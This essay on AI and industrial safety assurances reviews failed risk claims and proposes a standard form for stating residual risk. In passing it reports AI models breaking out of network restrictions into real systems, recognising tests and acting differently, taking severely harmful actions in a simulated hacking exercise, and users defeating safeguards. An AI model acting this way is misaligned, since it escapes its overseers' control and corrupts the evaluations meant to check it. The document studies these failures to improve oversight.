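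| Tesla FSD | "Ten times safer" than a human driver | Numeric | Airbag crashes compared with milder tow-away crashes | About three times, when both groups count airbag crashes | Journalists and a university researcher, time unknown |
| Waymo, 2026 | 82% fewer injury crashes | Numeric | 271.3 million driverless miles | The claim has held up so far | No one has found a serious error |
| Claude and known bioweapons, February 2026 | Risk "very low but not negligible" | Verbal | Filters that Anthropic thought covered everyone it had not exempted | The filters were off for about 50,000 people | Anthropic, 11 months after the gap opened |
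| Claude's hacking tests, 2026 | "no internet access" | Absolute | Network settings that no one had properly checked | Claude broke into real systems | Anthropic, up to 7 months |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | The model "could not access the live internet" | Absolute | Network restrictions, backed by monitoring | A model got online | OpenAI's monitoring, 15 minutes |

### Why the claims failed

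Twelve of the thirteen assurances were flawed, and at most one failed because of bad luck. An estimate of a small risk can be correct even if the accident happens the next day. Three Mile Island may have been such a case, since the *Reactor Safety Study* had identified the kinds of failure that caused it.

In six cases the problem was something the claimant had not considered or had not covered in its promise. TEPCO had not planned for a higher tsunami, and Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to several warnings at once. LexisNexis's promise covered the citations but not the rest of the answer. Workado's customers used its detector on a kind of text its model had not been trained on. Anthropic had overlooked its contractors' platforms, and the physicists at RHIC had overlooked a bias in their evidence.

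The other five do not fit this pattern. NASA's managers had a relevant record of booster failures and disregarded it. IntelliVision had no tests to support its claim, and Tesla compared two different kinds of crash. Anthropic's statement about internet access was false from the start, and OpenAI's barrier had a gap. In each case the problem lay in what the claim covered, so someone who asked only what the claim left out would have missed it.

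Sorting failures in this way involves hindsight. After almost any accident, an investigator can name something the analysis left out, so "outside the scope" can explain almost any failure. The explanation is most convincing when someone could have spotted the omission beforehand, as with the reliance on academic abstracts for Workado's detector.

### Numbers and words

Five of the six purely numeric claims had errors. Tesla's figure depended on an unsuitable comparison, and Pieces' rate of one in 100,000 lacked a unit. The exception is the figure from Waymo, which also publishes its data and method.

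However, a stated assumption can still be wrong, even if it follows published industry guidelines, as Boeing's assumption about pilots did. A faulty argument can also overstate a risk as well as understate it. Ord and colleagues report that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the flaw in the RHIC analysis and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original figure of two in a billion.

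Numerical assurances had the advantage that counting failures could refute them, as the Shuttle's two losses did. Verbal hedges are harder to refute. In June 2026 Anthropic called breaking its cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That phrase avoids an absolute claim, but a tester could have broken through ten times without contradicting it.

### Who found the errors

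Outsiders or accidents exposed nine of the twelve errors. The other three were in recent claims by AI developers about their own systems, for which the developers have most of the records. Anthropic first reported that Claude had broken into three organisations. It managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

Even then, Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. TechCentral.ie reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI confirmed five days later that its models were responsible.

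In some cases, people inside the organisation knew about the danger before an accident exposed the error. NASA's engineers thought the Shuttle far riskier than its managers did. TEPCO reports that engineers at Fukushima Daiichi drafted plans in the late 1990s to protect the plant against internal flooding and fire, but lacked the capability to carry them out. The company's reactor safety staff also expected events such as earthquakes and tsunamis to have a greater impact than equipment failures, yet TEPCO took no notable action on such events for ten years. Both organisations needed someone with the power to act on what their staff knew, rather than an outsider to discover the danger.

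### Does absolute wording delay correction?

TEPCO provides the best evidence that it does. The company admitted that if it had acknowledged a need for measures against severe accidents, it would have become "very difficult to explain that current nuclear power stations were sufficiently safe". It also feared losing a lawsuit over its permit. The German broadcaster DW reported that TEPCO said in 2012 that it worried new measures would "add momentum to anti-nuclear movements".

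These fears limited what TEPCO learned from other plants. In December 1999, a flood at the Blayais plant in France caused a loss of power. TEPCO studied why the flood defences had failed but paid no attention to how easily a flood could cut off all power, partly because it feared that admitting this possibility might lead to a long shutdown or the loss of its permit.

But TEPCO also gives cost and extra work as reasons for the delay, and the official guideline that reassured it made no absolute claim, only that the probability of a long loss of all power in Japan was "very low". So a verbal probability can also discourage improvements if a permit depends on it. NASA's managers were slow to abandon a numeric claim.

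Some absolute claims were corrected quickly. Anthropic identified the first three internet incidents by 24 July and made them public six days later, but it changed its "very low" rating for known bioweapons only about four months after the filter gap closed. TEPCO's permit depended on its safety claim, whereas Anthropic had much less to lose by correcting a sentence in a test prompt. The delays seem to depend more on how much a company had to lose by admitting an error than on how it worded the claim.

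### When the argument itself is wrong

Most of the twelve errors were argument failures. The earlier calculation of how such failures affect Anthropic's misalignment risk uses a formula that Ord and colleagues set out. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the argument is sound:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Here P(*X*) is the overall risk, and P(*X* | *A*) is the risk if the argument is sound, which is the figure a safety report gives.

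Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a million. Its argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is 1%. The overall risk is:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The overall risk is therefore about one in 10,000, a hundred times the report's estimate of one in a million. The possibility of a flaw accounts for 99% of that risk, so if the disaster happened, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed. This helps to explain why so few of the failures in the table look like bad luck. More detailed calculations that lowered the report's estimate to one in a billion would reduce the overall risk by only 1%, while halving the chance of a flaw would almost halve it.

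#### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in an argument's theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, and in the calculation.

- Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because physicists did not yet know about radioactive heating. His theory was incomplete.
- The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one type of lithium.
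- NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones, which was a calculation error.

If an argument's theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, its model a 99% chance and its calculation a 99.9% chance, the whole argument has a 98.8% chance of being sound. Even an argument this reliable cannot by itself support a claimed probability of one in a million.

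Published work contains many mistakes. A statistical model cited by Ord and colleagues suggests that if all journals received as much scrutiny as leading ones, they would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug roughly 1–2% of the time, although they know that a mistake could kill. A safety analyst probably has more time to check, but is unlikely to be thousands of times more reliable.

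The RHIC analysis took about 30 steps to reach its figure of two in a billion. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. The analysis was in fact flawed, because it gave too much weight to the Earth's survival. The physicists had argued that natural collisions at higher energies had never destroyed the Earth or the Moon. But even if such collisions did destroy planets, anyone asking the question would be living on one that had survived.

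*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example. In a talk about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, a physicist mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, though no one could be that sure they had made no mistake.

#### Is the second term just a guess?

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows P(not *A*) or P(*X* | not *A*), so the formula replaces a careful estimate with invented numbers. Ord and colleagues agree that accurate values are out of reach, but answer that crude ones are enough. When a report's estimate is extremely low, almost any plausible value for the risk under a flawed argument is higher, so allowing for a flaw raises the total. In the example above, if both guesses of 1% are ten times too high, the overall risk is about one in 500,000. If both are ten times too low, it is about one in 100.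 Both figures are higher than the report's one in a million.

They also use the formula in reverse, to work out what someone would have to believe to accept a risk. Suppose society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC, and a disaster there could kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flawed argument would have to be below 0.15%, and anyone who believes it is that low needs to give a reason.

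The same reasoning applies to the paper's own method. Suppose a report estimates a risk at one in a billion and the method raises that estimate to one in a million. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong should still estimate the risk at about one in ten million.

This answer works best for tiny estimates of enormous harms. It does not give the correct figure, and some flaws hardly matter. A misspelled chemical name in a report, for example, may not make the disaster any more likely. The formula also doesn't justify fear of everything. Dropping a pencil has some unknown chance of ending the world, but so does not dropping it, and there is no reason to think either chance is greater.

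A second, independent argument reduces the problem. The LHC's safety analysis used three arguments in sequence, so the second mattered only if the first was wrong, and the third only if both were. If each had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But arguments that rely on the same theory or data can fail together.

### How AI differs from reactors and aircraft

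AI developers have much shorter records than the operators of reactors or aircraft. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes this as a difference of degree, since the engineers who worried about Challenger had no large statistical trials either. But NASA had nearly 2,900 flights of similar boosters to draw on, and AI developers have no comparable record of attempted catastrophes. The paper's stronger point is that people who must make a decision have to use rough expert probabilities if nothing better exists.

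AI systems also change much faster. An airliner design can stay in service for thirty years, whereas the four hacking incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved four different models. Anthropic also revised its policy on catastrophic risks twice in April 2026. Tests can become useless within months. According to Axios, Anthropic said it was less confident about an internal model called Model 2 because the company's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Anthropic's staff were using the model heavily, although The Next Web reported that it had not been through the full set of pre-release tests.

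Adversaries are another difference. Reactors and aircraft have them too, but many of their failures, such as corrosion, don't involve anyone searching for weak points. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. If one prompt in 10,000 defeats a safeguard, testers who try 3,000 random prompts have a 74% chance of finding none that do, but an attacker who finds one can reuse and share it. Someone could even plant a trigger in a model that testers could not feasibly find unless they already knew it.

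Finally, unlike a pump, a model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for examining a model's internal activity showed that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing that it did. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 more readily admitted possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

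Better tests do not fully solve this problem. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the experiment cannot establish what they would do on a real network. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, partly because they had never included a hacking exercise with conflicting signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution.

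### When an absolute claim is justified

An absolute claim is reasonable if an argument rules out failure and the claim asserts only what the argument shows. The argument may rest on well-tested physics, as it does for the claim that a power reactor cannot explode like an atom bomb, or on a mathematical proof.

Suppose a program controls an insulin pump, and a proof shows that no input can make it command more than ten units in an hour. The manufacturer can truthfully write that the program "cannot command more than ten units an hour". But the proof doesn't show that ten units is safe for a particular patient, that the motor delivers the amount commanded, or that a nurse has loaded the right drug.

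Some computer scientists have argued that nobody could prove a superintelligent AI safe, because such a system could run any program and no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, answers that proofs about particular programs are still possible. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, and engineers have proved useful properties of much more complicated software.

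Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend such guarantees to advanced AI. Their proposal, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof or another quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification in the modeled world.

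They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence, partly because conditions change after the tests. For example, people may drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they get used to them. They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

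"Guaranteed safe" sounds more absolute than its definition. The guarantee can be either a proof that the system always meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. A system with a proven limit of one failure in a million uses would qualify if society had chosen that level of risk.

Critics of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal focus on the gap between mathematical proofs and the real world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather developers spent the time studying specific threats directly. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson writes that engineers have known the practical limits of such proofs for decades, and he is extremely sceptical that they will give strong guarantees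 against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the proposal's co-authors, defends the proposal against both critics.

In Ord and colleagues' formula, a proof can make P(*X* | *A*) zero. The disagreement is over *A*, which now includes the claims that the world model is adequate and that the specification covers the harms people care about. In the earlier example, where the theory, model and calculation had a combined 1.2% chance of a flaw, a perfect proof would remove the calculation errors and leave 1.1%. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications and cautious models that overstate what could go wrong.

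The proposal is therefore most convincing for narrow properties in well-understood environments. A proof that network software blocks every connection could have justified a claim about that software, but it would not have justified telling Claude that it had "no internet access" if someone had misconfigured the machine running the software.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

Twelve of the thirteen assurances were faulty, but these cases are on record because someone investigated the claims, often after an accident or a complaint. The proportion therefore doesn't show how common faulty assurances are in general.

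Suppose companies make 1,000 assurances and 50 are false. Investigators examine 40 of the false ones, because they led to accidents or looked suspicious, and only 20 of the true ones. Two-thirds of the assurances they examine are false, compared with 5% of all the assurances made. The unexamined group can be large. Each airliner design needs about 100 assurances, one for every failure that regulators assume could kill, but the table contains only one assurance about an airliner.

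The same selection affects the comparison between outsiders and claimants. If a company corrects a mistaken assurance before anyone else notices, the public may never hear about it, so outsiders may find a smaller share of all errors than the nine in twelve seen in these cases. Differences between companies are just as uncertain, because a developer that searches its records and publishes the results will appear in such a table more often than one that does neither. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote similarly in July 2026 that two disclosures by AI developers in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern".

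The cases can still disprove a universal claim. For example, one misleading figure shows that numbers do not always make an assurance reliable. To estimate how often assurances fail, researchers would have to list them before anyone knew the outcomes and follow all of them, including those that drew no complaints.

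## A standard for stating residual risk

Assurances would be easier to follow from the start if developers wrote them in a standard form. It might also have exposed some of the errors before anyone relied on the claims. Pieces would have had to give a unit for its figure of one in 100,000, and Anthropic would have had to state its assumption that the filters covered every user it had not exempted. AI developers have not agreed on a form, but recent proposals include most of the parts it would need.

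### Setting a limit on risk

A risk threshold is the most risk that a developer or regulator will accept, stated as a likelihood and a severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template in which an AI system must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals use it to do a given amount of damage. British nuclear regulators call the risk of a member of the public dying "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

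Estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues do not want companies to decide whether to release a model based on a single estimate. They recommend that a company first choose a risk threshold, then use it to set capability thresholds, and base most of its decisions on those, because capabilities are easier to test than risks. To set capability thresholds from a risk threshold, the company needs a risk model, which maps the steps that lead from an AI model's capabilities to harm. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI have built risk models for AI-assisted cyberattacks.

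Suppose a company will accept at most one chance in 10,000 per year that its model helps someone carry out a biological attack. It estimates a 10% chance that a serious group tries to use the model in a given year, and a 5% chance that the group gets past the safeguards. Together these give one chance in 200. To stay within the limit, the rest of the group's plan can succeed at most 2% of the time:

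0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001

A model therefore crosses the capability threshold if a group with its full help would succeed more than 2% of the time. If better safeguards cut the 5% to 1%, the company could accept a model that raised the group's chance of success to 10%.

Koessler and colleagues warn that a threshold may encourage artificially low estimates. If tests suggested that the group would succeed 4% of the time, an analyst could get below the limit by lowering the figure for the safeguards from 5% to 2%. NASA did something similar when it replaced the boosters' recorded failure rate with a lower one.

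If a company publishes every factor in its risk estimate, an outsider can find the one that changed, whereas a company that writes only "low" can relax its standard without changing its wording. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that the risk it found is acceptable. But the company can still bend the estimate to fit the limit, and this remains a serious problem wherever the same people choose both the limit and the numbers. An outside assessor should estimate each factor before seeing the company's figures.

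Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit itself. Whoever sets it has to weigh possible deaths against benefits and the cost of safeguards, and most people who would bear the risk have no say in a company's decisions.

### Arguing that a system meets the limit

A developer that has chosen a limit can use a safety case to argue that its system stays below it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The reader assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The developer must show that it followed its own safety framework and also explain why following it avoids unacceptable risk.

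In a sample case that Buhl and colleagues offer only as an illustration, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The case also allows for some improvement after release, including a year of expected progress in the tools and prompts that people use with the model. If the model improves by more than the case allows, the developer has to write a new one.

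No developer could support a yearly risk of one in ten million from experience, because by the rule of three that would take 30 million years without such an event. The developer would have to rely on an argument. Even if the argument had only a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, and the yearly risk in that case were one in 1,000, the overall risk would be one in a million, ten times the limit.

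Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics think safety cases can give false reassurance, and that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), at the University of York, give a more detailed critique in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but not enough of the method. Britain's nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965. Engineers in such industries start one when they begin a design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written about the decision to release a finished model, which they would justify with tests that found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe to fly because of the decisions its engineers made throughout development, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the argument that it is safe. Feakins and colleagues fear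 that AI safety cases could become "paper safety", documents that rubber-stamp a decision.

They accept that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the earlier stages and that researchers in the field test models rigorously. AI developers also have a practical reason to depend on tests. An engineer can calculate the load at which a turbine blade will break, but no one can calculate from a language model's design which requests it will refuse. This reason does not make the tests any stronger. A developer can still record decisions that reduce the danger, such as removing weapons research from the training data.

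In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to make the argument earlier, by producing structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a member of another team then looks for holes in the safety case and assesses the risk separately in a "dissent report", to which the training team has to respond. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every affected run.

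Someone writing a dissent could have caught an assumption such as "the model could not access the live internet". But the dissenter and the senior reviewers all work for OpenAI, so outsiders have reason to want a further check. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, says that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will provide one. It includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

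### Claims without requirements

A safety case starts from an objective, whereas a reader of a system card often has to guess what the test results were meant to show. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026) inferred 22 requirements that GPT-5 seemed meant to meet from 74 claims in OpenAI's system card. Twenty-nine of the claims supported a single requirement, about chemical and biological dangers, but only one supported the requirement that the model be fair.

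Some of the requirements were hardly testable. One amounted to a plan for further research on users' emotional dependence, which no measurement of the model could confirm. Others required only an improvement on earlier models, such as a lower rate of hallucinations, which a drop from 20% to 19% would satisfy. Because OpenAI had not stated its requirements, Khuu and colleagues had to infer the list and define some terms themselves, so other readers might produce a different list.

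A wider survey suggests that safety claims are particularly hard to verify. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, graded 412 claims from 68 model cards and 24 evaluation reports on a three-point scale. Of the safety claims, 26% were well supported, compared with 38% of all claims, and 28% had no adequate support, compared with 20% of all claims.

### How small doubts add up

Even if every claim has some support, a reader needs to know how much confidence the whole argument deserves. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate this with Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby. The people building the case first link every claim to its evidence. Challengers then search for "defeaters", reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence. A claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does everything that depends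 on it. The developer then lists the remaining doubts and decides whether to accept them. Assurance 2.0 allows probabilities only after the argument passes a logic check.

Barrett and colleagues use an invented claim that a company can detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. The claim has three parts, and they assign each a probability for illustration:

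- monitoring detects the attack within one day (60%);
- staff update the safety case within five days (90%);
- staff take the system offline within one more day (80%).

If these are independent, the chance that all three are true is their product:

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.43

The argument also depends on four side-claims, for example that no time passes between the steps and that a test of the shutdown procedure resembles a real emergency. Including all four lowers the result to 0.2.

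The other method in Assurance 2.0 adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from one:

1 − (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.3

With the side-claims, the doubts add up to more than one, so the result is zero. Because this method gives a minimum, zero means only that the evidence guarantees nothing. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but only multiplication needs it. Adding the doubts gives a valid minimum even when one cause, such as a budget cut, could make several parts fail together.

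To be 95% confident in the whole claim, the company would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. A complete safety case has many more parts. With 100 equally certain parts, the company would need 99.95% confidence in each.

One objection to this calculation is that its numbers are falsely precise. Nobody can tell whether they are 99.3% or 98% sure that a drill resembles an emergency, but using 98% for every part lowers the total to 87%. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 safety practitioners viewed quantified confidence negatively and one viewed it positively. More thorough developers also get a lower total, because each extra claim they spell out reduces it.

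Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the absolute figures mean little but are useful for comparisons. In the example, improving the monitoring from 60% to 90% would raise the total by half, while improving the shutdown from 80% to 90% would raise it by only an eighth. The company should therefore work on monitoring first, even if all the figures are rough. This is a good reply for engineers deciding what to fix, but it doesn't justify publishing "95% confident" as if someone had measured it. The objection remains strong against a single percentage for confidence, but is much weaker against a range for likelihood, because a developer with poor evidence can make the range wide.

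### A form with nine fields

The table combines these proposals with recommendations from earlier work on probability language, advertising and safety frameworks. The combination of all nine fields, the parts marked "new" and the three worked examples that follow do not come from any of these sources.

| Field | What the developer writes | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Event and severity | What counts as a failure, and how much harm it does | Koessler and colleagues |
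| Scope and exclusions | The system version, uses, users and period, and what the claim leaves out | Buhl and colleagues; the list of exclusions is new |
| Likelihood | A range with a unit, and a word from a named scale | The IPCC's guidance and Budescu's experiments |
| Confidence | One of five grades, with a reason | The IPCC's guidance |
| Evidence | What the testers did, the number of independent trials and the number of failures | Buhl and colleagues; the FTC's order against IntelliVision |
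| Assumptions | Anything that would undermine the claim if it were false | Barrett and colleagues |
| Who checked | The checkers' names and access, and any power the developer had over their report | OpenAI's dissent reports and METR's reviews; naming the developer's powers is new |
| Expiry and reopening events | A date, and events that end the claim sooner | Buhl and colleagues; the fixed end date is new |
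| Log of changes | Every change of wording or rating, with the reason | Stelling and colleagues |

The last four fields help readers notice when a claim has stopped being true. OpenAI already has a version of the expiry rule. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must revise its model reports if further training changes a model's abilities or if new connections to other software increase the risk.

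### A model card

Suppose the card for an imaginary chatbot, Heron 2, says: "Heron 2 is highly robust against attempts to obtain instructions for chemical weapons." In the form, the developer might write:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and severity | One attempt obtains complete, correct instructions for a chemical weapon that could kill ten or more people |
| Scope and exclusions | Heron 2.0 in our public app, in English and Spanish. Excludes other languages, customers we exempt from the filters, and stolen copies |
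| Likelihood | Between zero and 1 in 200 per attempt; "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale |
| Confidence | Medium, because our testers had two weeks and attackers will have longer |
| Evidence | Testers tried 600 different methods once each on the released version. None succeeded |
| Assumptions | The filters check every request, and attackers' methods resemble our testers' |
| Who checked | An outside laboratory, with full access to the test records. We had no veto over its report |
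| Expiry and reopening events | 30 June 2027, or sooner if we change the model or filters, or someone reports a success |
| Log of changes | First version, 4 January 2027 |

The upper limit of one in 200 comes from the rule of three, which gives 3/600. An auditor would first test the assumption about the filters by going to every place where people can use the model, including any contractor platform, and sending a harmless request that should trigger the filters.

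Next, the auditor would prepare 300 new attacks and decide before running them what result would contradict the claim. A reasonable rule is to reject the claim if five or more attacks succeed. This would happen less than 2% of the time if the true rate were one in 200, and about 95% of the time if it were 3%. Even if no attacks succeeded, the test would not confirm the developer's figure, because 300 failed attacks alone support an upper limit of only one in 100.

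The developer might object that an entry like this helps attackers, since someone who reads that the tests covered English and Spanish will try Portuguese. For most fields, the developer can address this by publishing the number of methods and successes and describing the methods only to the auditor. If the entry left out the languages, attackers would still try others, and honest customers might wrongly assume that the tests covered theirs.

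The objection is much stronger for a specific weakness that the developer has found but not yet fixed. The developer should then tell the auditor, widen the published range to allow for the weakness, and state publicly that it has withheld one exclusion. After fixing the weakness, the developer can describe it in the change log.

### A safety framework

A framework is a promise about future models, so its likelihood field contains a limit instead of an estimate. Suppose the original statement is "We will deploy a model only if our safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm from cyberattacks."

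| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and severity | A cyberattack that does more than $1 billion of damage and that the attackers could not have carried out without one of our models |
| Scope and exclusions | All our models together, including those only our staff use. Excludes stolen models, for which we set a separate limit |
| Likelihood | The top of our estimated range must stay below 1 in 1,000 per year; "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale |
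| Confidence | At least medium. If it is lower, we act as if the risk were over the limit |
| Evidence | A risk model with a range for each factor, and at least 20 forecasts every six months that outsiders can score |
| Assumptions | We list them in each risk report, with the name of the person who tests each one |
| Who checked | An outside assessor, who estimates each factor before seeing our figures |
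| Expiry and reopening events | One year, or sooner if attackers use any company's AI in an attack that does more than $100 million of damage |
| Log of changes | Replaces "sufficiently minimize". We judged our current models by both wordings and published the results |

An auditor can check much of this from documents, including whether the assessor's estimates arrived before the company's, whether multiplying the top of each range gives less than one in 1,000, and whether the company withheld a model when its confidence was low.

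Billion-dollar attacks are too rare for the auditor to check the one in 1,000 by counting them, so the framework also requires forecasts of more common events, which the auditor can score with the Brier score. For each forecast, *p* is the probability the company gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average of the squared differences over all *N* forecasts:

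Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Here are five invented forecasts for one half-year:

| Event within six months | Forecast | Happened? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider finds a general way past the filters | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| The filters stop running on any platform for more than an hour | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
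| Our next model passes the eight-hour hacking test | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
| An intruder gets into an employee's account | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| A rival releases a model with similar hacking ability | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |

The squared differences add up to 1.3025, which gives a score of 0.26. The company did slightly worse than someone who answered 50% every time. More than half of the total comes from the first forecast, where the company was too confident in its filters.

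Five forecasts are too few for a firm conclusion. If the events were independent and all five probabilities were right, the company would still score 0.26 or worse about 15% of the time. With 100 forecasts of the same kind, a score that bad would almost never be due to chance. The auditor should also choose the questions, because a company could get an excellent score by forecasting only events that are almost certain to happen.

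The objection that catastrophes are too rare to score still matters. A company that forecasts break-ins well may forecast billion-dollar attacks badly, because nobody has corrected its guesses about those. The Brier score also barely distinguishes between tiny probabilities. If a disaster doesn't happen, a forecast of one in 1,000 scores 0.000001 and a forecast of one in a million scores practically zero, so the auditor learns almost nothing about which was right. A bad score on common events can expose a careless or overconfident company and is a reason to distrust its estimates for rare events too, but a good score is weaker evidence that those estimates are right.

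### A regulatory filing

Suppose a company tells a regulator, "We assess the catastrophic risk from theft of our model as low." A thief would want the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computers could run a copy of the model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and severity | Someone steals the weights of Heron 2 and uses them in an incident that kills more than 50 people |
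| Scope and exclusions | Theft and use within the next 12 months. Excludes theft by national intelligence agencies |
| Likelihood | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 per year; "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. We put the chance of theft at 1–5%, and the chance that a theft leads to such an incident at 0.1–2% |
| Confidence | Low, because the second factor is the judgement of six experts |
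| Evidence | An outside firm made three attempts to break in. One reached a server that held the weights. We have closed that route but not tested the repair |
| Assumptions | Only 40 employees can copy the weights, and all copies are in two data centres |
| Who checked | The same outside firm. Its full report is in a confidential annex, and we removed nothing from it |
| Expiry and reopening events | Six months, or sooner after any break-in or if we store a copy at a third site |
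| Log of changes | In our last filing the top of the range was 1 in 5,000. We raised it after the break-in test |

With the confidential annex, the auditor can hire someone to repeat the successful break-in and see whether the repair works. The auditor can also count the employees whose accounts can copy the weights. If there are 55 instead of 40, the assumption is false, and the company has to revise the filing. The six experts should give their figures separately, so that the regulator can see whether they agree about the danger or, like Kent's colleagues, only about the wording.

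One of the three attempts in the break-in test succeeded, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 86%. If a third of serious attempts succeed, a 1–5% chance of theft means that a serious attempt happens in only 3–15% of years. The company's estimate therefore depends mostly on how rarely anyone tries, and the filing contains no evidence about that. An auditor would ask for records of past attempts. The estimate also excludes intelligence agencies, which are probably the most capable thieves, so the regulator could ask for a separate estimate that includes them.

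All three statements use the same phrase from the IPCC's scale, although the first allows one success in 200 attempts and the third includes a risk as low as one in 100,000 per year. The phrase is useful mainly in a summary, where people will describe the risk in words anyway and should at least use words with a published definition.

A company might refuse to publish such a filing because the headline would be "one-in-1,000 chance of mass death". The experiments with climate reports and drug leaflets suggest that words alone can alarm people more than figures do, since readers overestimated small chances most when they saw no figures. But people may react differently to a small chance of mass death.

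Fear of alarming the public is still a strong objection for the first company to publish a figure, because that company may look more dangerous than a rival that writes only "low". Better wording cannot solve this problem, but a regulator could by requiring every developer to give a range on the same form, so that the public would compare the ranges.
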